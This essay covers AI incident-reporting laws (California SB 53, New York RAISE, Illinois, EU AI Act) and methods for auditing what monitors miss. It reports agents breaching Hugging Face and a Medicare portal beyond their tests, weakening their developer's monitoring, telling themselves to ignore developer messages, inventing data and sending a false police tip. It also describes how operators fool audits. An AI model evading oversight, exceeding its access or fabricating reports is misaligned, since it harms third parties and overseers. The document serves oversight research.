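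The evidence that incentives affected disclosure is stronger than the evidence that they affected detection. Nolan recounts that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the German wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such incidents. If the employees are right, the company had detected this misbehaviour and preferred not to publicise it.

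Inexperience therefore seems the best explanation for the missing monitors, but incentives may well have influenced the decisions to let the June run continue and to restart testing in July. No published document records what the staff on call thought they would lose by stopping the run, so the role of incentives is much less certain here than at Meta, where employees wrote down the revenue at stake. The coming years should provide better evidence. If inexperience was the main problem, developers will probably keep their new monitors running now that they know the danger. If incentives were the main problem, developers will probably reduce coverage once public attention fades, to save the 20 percent overhead.

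## Companies reporting their own AI incidents

When a monitor catches an AI agent misbehaving, the company still has to decide whether the event is an incident that it must report. This is a second detection step, in which people apply a legal definition. If a company's monitors catch 80 percent of serious events and its lawyers decide that a quarter of those meet the definition, the overseer hears about 20 percent of serious events. The company knows about another 60 percent that it doesn't report, and it can't attribute those omissions to the technology.

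### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws that make AI developers report certain incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2025) in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT. Most of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reporting. As of December 2026, only the California and EU laws are in force.

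| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
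| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of yearly sales |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets more specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

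The states' deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a company that is still debating whether an event qualifies can argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start as soon as the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That leaves less room for delay. But the facts may be scattered around the company, as they were at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, and a court might have to decide when the company as a whole had learned them.

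The fines are small for companies of this size. If California discovered one in 20 unreported incidents, the expected penalty for not reporting one would be at most $50,000, the same as the cost of pausing a single evaluation in the earlier example. California and New York can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller developers have to report but face no fine under these laws if they don't. The EU's maximum fine is much higher. It would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in sales, and it rises with sales.

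Reporting also takes fairly little effort. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that they go to the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed. Confidentiality makes a company more willing to report, but it also prevents journalists and researchers from checking whether the report is complete.

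### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach may not have been a "critical safety incident", although most people would call it an incident. All three state laws define "critical safety incident" in the same way, with four categories.

The first is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if this results in death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody, and even the theft of OpenAI's most powerful model would not qualify without a death or injury.

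The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The known damage to Hugging Face was far less than that. A fall in a company's share price wouldn't count toward the $1 billion, because the laws exclude lost equity.

The third kind of incident is loss of control of a frontier model, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

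That leaves the fourth category, in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and find each uncertain.

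They wrote in July, before OpenAI and outside investigators had published most of the details. Those details don't settle whether the agents were deceptive, because the agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions but also wrote quite openly about what they were doing.

The California law's exception for evaluations doesn't seem to cover the one OpenAI was running. The exception applies only to evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and ExploitGym measures hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably falls outside the exception. KQED describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that seems too broad.

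They expect the requirement of increased catastrophic risk to be the hardest to meet, because the breach did limited financial damage and was far from an event that kills dozens of people. Someone could still argue that the breach meets it, because the laws' definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human supervision and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But that person would also have to connect this breach to a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

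An event must meet all three conditions. A lawyer who gave each a 60 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that OpenAI had to report at about 22 percent, and would probably conclude that it did not have to. California's officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His office receives the reports, so other developers will probably take his view seriously when they assess their own incidents.

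The two cases OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened its internal monitoring, may come closer to requiring a report. They happened during routine coding, so the exception for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would still have no duty to report them unless the agents had used deception and shown that a catastrophe was materially more likely. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a company may be unable to judge this without further investigation, and reporting is meant to produce that kind of information.

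The definition was once broader. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that California's legislators narrowed a requirement to report hacking to cases where physical harm occurred. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original bill covered events with only the potential for serious harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. New York dropped both provisions when it adopted California's approach.

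### When the duty depends on an optional assessment

Besides incident reports, a large developer in all three states must provide a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months, but a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise.

Suppose one company spends $2 million studying whether its internal agents could escape, and finds three serious weaknesses. Another asks an employee to fill in a two-page form and finds none. Both send the state an accurate summary, so the careful company looks worse. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that reports its findings this way has a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

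California requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the state can fine a developer for not following its own framework. But the developer writes the framework, and the law does not prescribe how thorough an assessment must be. The law also lets the developer choose a different reporting schedule, as long as it is reasonable. In New York, the regulator has to agree to any change in the schedule.

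The same problem affects incident reports, because a developer that doesn't monitor its evaluations learns fewer facts that it might have to report. Requiring a minimum level of periodic assessment would help. Arnold and Llerena note that, according to METR and other evaluators, periodic assessments would also give companies less reason to rush an assessment just before a release.

### How long companies have taken

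Companies have disclosed several incidents that probably did not meet the states' definition, though some disclosures were slow. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases. In one, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but took a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

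Google took even longer to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. It did so nearly two months after the hacks, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies sooner.

Unlike OpenAI's delay, nearly all of Anthropic's came before anyone at the company knew about the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened this delay, but it would have cut OpenAI's delay in Australia roughly in half. To shorten delays like Anthropic's, overseers need some way to make companies look for incidents sooner.

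Another of Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. It was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, though the company could easily have treated it as too trivial to mention.

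A company can have honest reasons to wait before reporting an incident. Anthropic's first description of its own hacking incidents was too generous to the models, and the company had to correct it after a longer investigation. But a company can send a short notice first and explain later, and all three state laws allow developers to amend their reports. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach one day after learning of it, although the attack was already public by then. In Australia, OpenAI apparently knew about the breach before the government did. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but a company under no outside pressure can more easily justify another few weeks of investigation.

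### OpenAI's own reporting rules

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, which means AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

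| Track | Time until publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed limit |

OpenAI promises to favour disclosure even when it isn't sure how significant an incident is. An employee who thinks the teams have wrongly decided against publishing can appeal to senior leaders.

The framework covers far more than the state laws do. On the day it was announced, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, none of which involved death or injury. In one, a model searched public code for other people's passwords to online services and then invented earnings data when it could not get the real figures. In another, which people outside the company probably would not have discovered, a model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developer.

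The weakness is in the slowest track, which has no deadline and will generally handle complex cases involving third parties. The Medicare breach would presumably have been one of them. Outsiders need information most urgently when an agent has entered their systems. OpenAI may issue an initial notice while it investigates, which would solve much of the problem if it did so routinely.

OpenAI also makes every decision itself, including final decisions on appeals. Its senior leaders are responsible for the company's reputation and release dates, so they have the same conflict of interest as an operator choosing a threshold. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standards. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Until then, outsiders can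 judge the framework by what OpenAI discloses, but they don't know how many cases it considered and rejected.

### New demands from Washington and Brussels

The White House became more involved after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. According to Hoefer, its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting them to federal officials. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

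Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance the day after Michael's appointment. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not any outsider is harmed. The guidance also covers near misses, which fall short of an incident but create a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

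The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. More importantly, the earlier warning signs might too. An agent reached the internet in May, which was arguably a control incident and at least a near miss. If the company had reported it then, someone outside might have asked why the evaluations were still running.

All three states can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, provided it is at least roughly as strict. If a state approved the new guidance for this purpose, a developer that opted in would break state law by ignoring the guidance. But opting in is voluntary, and a developer would have little reason to replace the state's narrow duty with a wider one, except perhaps to avoid dealing with several regulators.

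OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether the law required this. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", and Fischer and Presta explain that the breach arguably was not one. It did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding.

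The AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. In October the Commission sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking among other things whether the agents had breached any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still studying the answers in early December. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, expected the Commission to open formal investigations that month or in January.

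According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, so those investigations may not depend on whether the companies should have reported anything. Legal experts have questioned this interpretation because the Act exempts research. If the Commission prevails, however, European law will penalise a developer for not looking for risks, which the American laws hardly do.

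### Aviation and banking

Nobody has an independent count of AI incidents, so it's hard to tell what share of them companies report. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. If the summary lists none, legislators won't know whether companies had a safe year or the definition of a critical incident excluded everything that went wrong.

Incident reporting is more complete in aviation. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare nine industries and cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems receive about 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 percent of the reports and add details to another 7 percent that came from other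 sources.

Part of the reason may be that a bird strike is hard to hide and seldom embarrasses the airline. An agent's escape inside a company's own network may leave no trace visible to outsiders. Even so, outsiders have found several of the known AI incidents, including the Hugging Face breach and the edits to the German programming wiki. All three states let the public report incidents, but the agencies only have to review developers' reports. Requiring them to review the public's reports too would be an easy way to catch some of the incidents companies leave out.

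Enforcement is stronger in banking. US banks must actively monitor transactions, so TD Bank could not excuse its failure to report payments by saying that its software had never flagged them. It agreed to pay $3.1 billion, more than 3,000 times California's maximum fine for failing to report an AI incident. TD's failures went on for years, so the cases aren't equivalent, but banks now have a good idea of what they could lose by trying to save money on detection.

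### How wide should the definition be?

DWT reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected to her state's original bill because it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A company that can't tell which events it must report may report everything or waste time on legal advice. Companies also have a reason to write vague reports or avoid writing them, because a detailed report could reveal a weakness that hackers might use and, Hoefer notes, could help someone sue the company.

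Too many reports can also hide the important ones. Suppose a narrow definition produces 100 reports a year, 20 of them about serious problems, and a regulator reads them all. A wider definition produces 5,000 reports, 50 of them serious, but the regulator has time to read only 1,000. If it picks them at random, it will find about 10 serious problems, half as many as under the narrow definition. A regulator could avoid this by sorting the reports with software or asking for quarterly totals of the minor ones. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million records from its own evaluations, so sorting 5,000 reports with software should be feasible.

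In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, Arnold and Llerena recommend making developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. They also recommend independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on which data developers must keep. They would choose which events to report based on how much each would change the government's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous new abilities, and security failures would all qualify. They suggest a short report for this wide group of events and more demanding disclosures for a narrower one. Regulators could adjust the rules as they learn.

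This seems a good answer to the complaint about burden, since a few sentences about a near miss take little effort to write. Wei and Heim raise a harder problem. Reporting systems can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few do both well, because companies that fear punishment report less. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The US aviation regulator, for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

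Widening the definition could also discourage detection. Suppose a good monitor finds 200 near misses a year and a poor one finds 20. If each report costs the company $5,000 in staff time and legal advice, the poor monitor saves it $900,000 a year. If each report costs $100, the saving is only $18,000, which is unlikely to influence the company's choice of monitor. A broad reporting duty therefore needs short reports. It probably also needs a minimum standard of monitoring, because a company may worry much more about what its reports reveal than about the time they take.

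## How an outsider can measure what a classifier misses

A regulator can enforce a minimum standard of monitoring only if it can tell how much a company's monitors miss. The violations a classifier catches are easy to count because each one leaves a record, but the ones it misses are unlabeled among the cases it let through. Those cases may outnumber the misses by a thousand to one, and often only the operator can see all of them.

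A classifier can have high accuracy and still miss most violations, as in the earlier advertising example. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a keyword filter that classified nearly 95 percent of comments from news sites correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. They could calculate that share because people had already labelled every comment. An overseer has no such labels, so it must estimate recall by sampling unflagged cases, planting its own violations or comparing two detectors.

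### Sampling the cases that nobody flagged

The most direct method is to check a random sample of unflagged items by hand. Suppose a platform leaves 10 million items unflagged in a month, and reviewers check 3,000 of them at random and find no violations. If 0.1 percent of the unflagged items were violations, a sample of that size would contain none about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The reviewers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 0.1 percent, which still allows up to 10,000 missed violations. Statisticians use the "rule of three" for such cases, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n checks that find nothing.

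If the classifier caught 5,000 violations that month, its recall could be anywhere from 33 percent (5,000 / 15,000) to 100 percent. To show that recall was at least 90 percent, reviewers would have to check about 54,000 items without finding a violation.

Finding a few violations doesn't narrow the range much. If three of the 3,000 items were bad, the best estimate would be 10,000 misses, but anything from about 2,000 to 29,000 would be plausible, so recall could be between 15 and 71 percent. Wei and colleagues calculate that an overseer needs about 9,500 labels to estimate a 1 percent rate to within a fifth of its true value, and about 96,000 to estimate a 0.1 percent rate that closely.

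Reviewers can find misses faster by concentrating on items that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million items are in this band, and 4 percent of them are violations. A simple random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 items from the band, about one of them a violation. If reviewers take half their sample from the band, they will find about 60 violations there. They can then estimate that the band contains 4,000 misses, give or take about 1,000. Since there are at least 3,000 misses, recall is at most about 62 percent.

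But the other 1,500 checks have to cover the remaining 9.9 million items, and even if they find no misses, those items could contain nearly 20,000 more. Sampling near the threshold therefore works well for proving that an operator misses a lot but poorly for proving that it misses little. An overseer shouldn't neglect the low-scoring items, because an operator that trained its classifier on its own past decisions may have many misses with very low scores.

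Wei and colleagues recommend grouping items by a classifier's score, labelling a few from each group, and then doing most of the remaining labelling in the groups where the first labels leave the most uncertainty. In their simulations, this reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. If the classifier sorts the items poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because people judge every sampled item and each group is weighted by its size.

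Wei and colleagues also tried the method on public Reddit comments. Moderators removed at most about 10 percent of personal attacks in a forum on politics, and at most 84 percent in one on legal advice. These are upper limits because Wei and colleagues could not read many of the removed comments and assumed that every removal was correct.

Operators can do this on a much larger scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates every day what share of views goes to material that breaks its rules. Pinterest samples items with many views and high risk scores more often, then weights each sampled item to correct for its chance of selection. For the same number of labels, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views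 alone.

A large AI model does most of the labelling at Pinterest, which cuts the cost by more than 90 percent. But even a very accurate labeller can distort the estimated violation rate when violations are rare. If 0.1 percent of views are violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, about half the apparent violations are mistakes and the estimate is nearly double the true rate. An outside auditor who used an AI labeller would therefore need people to confirm the violations it found, or the operator could fairly dispute the result.

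Pinterest's system has run for more than a year, so daily measurement is feasible for a large platform. However, the company keeps the rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders don't know how much it misses.

### Planting known violations

An overseer can also submit planted violations and count how many the operator catches. If the operator catches 300 of 400, the estimated recall is 75 percent, give or take about 4 percentage points. This takes far fewer cases than sampling ordinary traffic, where violations may be rare, because every planted case is a violation. If the overseer waits to see whether the operator closes the account, the test covers the whole process and will reveal gaps in coverage, backlogs and weak responses, as well as violations that the classifier scores too low.

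The estimate is right only if the planted cases resemble real ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of familiar types of fraud and 20 percent of new types, and real frauds are split evenly between the two. Its true recall is 55 percent, but an overseer who planted only familiar frauds would measure 90 percent. It helps to copy frauds that victims have reported and misses that reviewers have found by sampling, but even a skilled tester may not think of everything that real offenders do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that risks aren't necessarily low just because red teams, groups of testers who search an AI system for weaknesses, find none.

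The operator must also be unable to recognise the planted cases. Suppose its classifier's true recall is 40 percent, but the operator recognises 60 percent of the planted cases and flags them all. The classifier will catch 40 percent of the rest, so measured recall will be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40, or 76 percent. The operator could recognise planted cases by new accounts with no history, repeated wording or an unusual way of paying.

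An operator that knows when the test is taking place can lower its threshold for the day, without needing to recognise individual test cases. The overseer should therefore plant harmless cases too and count how many the operator wrongly flags. If the overseer hides the test in ordinary traffic, the operator can't lower its threshold without also blocking real customers.

### Comparing two detectors

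The third method comes from ecology. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

Two detectors that examine the same cases can take the place of the two catches. If one finds n₁ violations, the other finds n₂, and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total N is

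N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose detector A finds 600 frauds, detector B finds 500, and 300 are on both lists. A found 300 of B's 500 frauds, so its recall is about 60 percent, and the estimated total is 600 × 500 / 300, or 1,000. Together the detectors found 800 different frauds, so both missed about 200. When the counts are small, statisticians usually prefer (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each detector found and m is the number both found. This gives about 999 here.

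Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after two people inspect a program, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). In one set of experiments, researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of several documents to compare the estimates with the true number. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to AI agents' actions that are missing from logs, but so far only with synthetic data.

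The formula assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that A is no more likely to catch a fraud that B catches than one that B misses. This is rarely exactly true, because some frauds are easy for any detector to catch. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds, half of them easy and half hard, and each detector catches 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each catches 500, including 410 that both catch. The formula gives a total of 500 × 500 / 410, or about 610. Since the detectors caught 590 different frauds between them, the overseer would conclude that both had missed only 20, when both had missed 410.

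An operator could supply a second detector trained on the same data as the first, so that both tend to catch the same cases. An overseer should instead choose one that uses different evidence, such as payment records rather than the text of advertisements. With three or more detectors, statisticians can also test for this tendency and partly correct for it.

False positives cause the opposite error, because they lengthen the lists without adding real matches. If one list contains every violation and half the entries on the other are false positives, the formula gives twice the true total. People should therefore confirm the cases on both lists before applying the formula.

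The second detector has to examine cases before the operator blocks any of them. Victims' complaints can't serve as the second list because people complain about frauds that reached them, so the list would include few that the operator stopped in time. Comparing the two lists would make the operator's recall look close to zero.

### How an operator can pass without detecting more

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. The cars passed laboratory tests for years. The fraud came out in 2015, after researchers put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

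Online platforms can often tell which questions come from an auditor, which makes it easier to answer those questions differently. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators normally have to announce an audit in advance. The paper studies fairness, measured as the difference between two groups in how often the classifier gives a favourable decision. In its model, a platform answers its users honestly but changes some of its answers to the auditor. The auditor looks for cheating by comparing the platform's answers with data whose correct labels the auditor already knows.

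This check provably fails if the platform knows which data the auditor will use, because the platform can then choose answers that look both fair and honest whenever such answers exist. Keeping the data secret helps, but often not enough. In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census records, platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Auditors who used up to 5,000 cases eliminated the cheating in only one of four tests, where the task was to tell whether someone in a photograph was smiling. On harder tasks, honest classifiers make more mistakes, so a few false answers don't stand out. These results are for the worst case, in which the platform sees all the auditor's questions at once and recognises them.

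Small audits are especially easy to fake. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in an audit of 400 people, a platform could hide a one-percentage-point difference between two groups by changing two answers. With 200 people in each group, each changed answer shifts one group's rate by half a point.

Faking recall is harder in one respect, because the operator has to catch violations in the test that it would otherwise miss. But an operator whose threshold is too high can lower it for the test, and one with a poor classifier can have staff check the test cases by hand.

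An operator can answer an audit honestly and change its classifier afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that can switch to any new model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. If the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than choosing them at random. Even if the auditor tested 10 percent of all possible cases in each of the two groups being compared, the platform could still move the difference between the groups across 90 percent of its possible range. The result covers fairness in yes-or-no classifiers, but the same problem applies to recall. An operator that remembers 400 planted cases can keep catching those while it loosens the classifier on everything else.

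An operator can also move harm to places that the measure doesn't cover. Meta's software did this on a large scale when it showed advertisements blocked in Taiwan to people in other countries. More subtly, an operator can make harmful material look safer to the classifier. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, examine a rule that keeps the average risk score of everything a platform recommends below a published limit. Suppose the platform can show a harmful video with either of two captions, and the classifier scores it 0.95 with the first and 0.15 with the second. If the limit is 0.20, the platform could show only this video with the second caption and still comply.

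Burnat and Davidson propose fixing this by grouping versions of the same material and giving each version the highest score in its group. The video then scores 0.95 whichever caption it has. They tested this on 500 randomly generated catalogues with a limit of 0.20. A platform that maximised its own benefit showed only harmful material under the original rule, but under the new rule about 12 percent of what it showed was harmful, on average.

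They also prove that the harmful share can't exceed the average score divided by the lowest score of any harmful group. If every harmful group scores at least 0.85, a platform with an average of 0.20 can show at most 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24 percent, harmful material. But if the classifier gives every version of one harmful video a score of 0.05 or less, the limit rises to at least 400 percent, which rules nothing out. The proof therefore gives no protection against violations that the classifier misses in every version. It also assumes that the auditor has grouped and labelled the material correctly and that the platform can't invent versions outside the groups. The catalogues were artificial, so they don't show how often real platforms exploit a classifier's misses.

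### Unannounced tests

Unannounced tests are the equivalent of driving the car on an ordinary road. An auditor who is already running an official test can secretly submit some of the same cases through ordinary accounts and compare the answers. If the operator changes m of its n official answers and the auditor makes k secret checks, each with a chance q of going unrecognised, Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the probability of catching at least one changed answer as

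1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ.

Suppose an operator catches 240 of 400 violations but changes 60 answers so that it appears to catch 300. With 20 secret checks, each with an 80 percent chance of going unrecognised, the auditor has about a 92 percent chance of detecting the exaggeration. If the operator changed only two answers, the chance would be about 8 percent. A few secret checks are therefore likely to expose a large exaggeration but not a small one.

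Unannounced tests also create other problems. A planted advertisement for a fake investment must lead to a harmless page in case a real person clicks on it. Reviewers who spend time on planted cases have less time for real ones, and an operator's security staff may mistake a test for an attack. The auditor must guard the results, because a list of planted frauds that got through would be useful to fraudsters. Some tests, such as those that use real images of child abuse, may be illegal without special permission. An auditor paid by the operator may also not want to test it without warning.

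Auditors can also use encryption to hide from the operator which cases they check. In a system that Godinot and colleagues proposed in 2026, the operator first classifies a large set of cases and locks in its answers. The auditor then secretly retrieves the answers to a smaller random sample. To fake a good result, the operator has to change answers throughout the large set. In their experiments, this roughly doubled the auditor's chance of detecting manipulation. With 50 secret checks, the chance rose from 20 to 36 percent for one set of credit card data, but only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent for a set of Twitter posts in which one group was very small.

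The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so little privacy is lost. The method also needs little computation, and retrieving an answer took less than four seconds even from the largest database tested. But the operator knows what is in the large set, so a wealthy company could have its staff check every case by hand.

### Preserved logs

An overseer could search preserved logs for misses, as OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own. This works only if the logs include unflagged cases, along with each case's score, the threshold in force and what the operator did. Dobi and colleagues' system at Pinterest keeps comparable records for its daily samples, including the labels and the versions of the policy and AI model used to produce them, so that someone can later audit any published figure.

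Keeping everything would be a serious risk to privacy. A chatbot's logs contain medical questions and confessions, and an AI developer's logs contain trade secrets and sometimes passwords. These logs would attract hackers, and some people have a legal right to have their data deleted. Keeping only a random sample reduces these risks. If a platform kept 1 percent of its 10 million unflagged items, it would have 100,000, about as many as an overseer needs to measure a miss rate of 0.1 percent. The overseer, or software that the operator can't influence, should choose the sample.

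An overseer can also make logs hard to alter undetected, even if it doesn't read them. Every hour, the operator sends the overseer a cryptographic fingerprint of its log, a short string of characters that would change if anyone edited a single entry. Mixing in some random data keeps the fingerprint from revealing anything about the log's contents. If the operator later hands over a log that doesn't match, the overseer knows someone has changed it. This doesn't detect events the operator never recorded, so the overseer should also check that its own planted cases appear in the log.

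### Committing to the audited model

The same technique can commit the operator to a particular classifier. Before an audit, the operator sends the overseer a fingerprint of the model and its threshold. If the overseer can later inspect the model the operator is running, the operator can't pass off a different model as the one the auditor tested. The overseer doesn't need to keep a copy of the model, which hackers might steal and study for weaknesses.

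It is hard to prove that the model an outsider tests is the one making decisions about real users. The operator could use cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing else about the model, but Godinot and colleagues note that these may require a lot of computation. The operator could also use secure chips that certify which software they are running, but then everyone has to trust the chips' manufacturer.

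Overly rigid commitment rules can also make a classifier less safe. Fraudsters change their methods constantly, and an operator that needed a new audit for every update would catch fewer fraudsters. A sensible rule would let the operator update at any time but require a new fingerprint for each version, with random checks on some versions. The fingerprint covers only the software, so an operator could still keep the same model and threshold but halve the number of people who review its flags.

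### Access for outside researchers

Researchers with access to a platform's data can sample unflagged cases themselves, without relying on the operator's figures. Their experience so far has been mixed. Godinot and colleagues mention that errors in data from Facebook undermined published research, and that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of political polarisation. In 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for not giving researchers access to public data.

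Operators are right to worry about privacy, particularly with private messages, which people can often recognise even with the names removed. They could let researchers work only on the company's own computers, so that no data leaves. But the operator can then see what the researchers search for, which is how Meta made scams "not findable" by Japanese regulators. It would be safer to give an independent body a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones, and let researchers search it there. That body would need strong security to protect the sensitive data, but the operator could no longer clean up the cases it expected someone to check.

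## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor with good methods and plenty of data may still understate an operator's misses if the operator is its client. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from one operator and finds that the operator's recall is 40 percent, not the 90 percent it claims. If reporting this raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an expected $100,000 in the next year alone. If the auditor files a false report and is caught, it loses its licence, worth $2 million, but the chance of being caught is only 2 percent, so the expected loss is $40,000. The auditor therefore does better financially by overlooking the misses.

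An auditor can be lenient without lying if it tests only familiar kinds of fraud, accepts whatever sample the operator offers, or stops looking early. The operator doesn't have to ask for leniency, because it can hire the auditor that was easiest on its competitors. Careful work also costs more, so an operator that picks the cheapest auditor may get a lenient one by accident.

### An experiment with 473 factories

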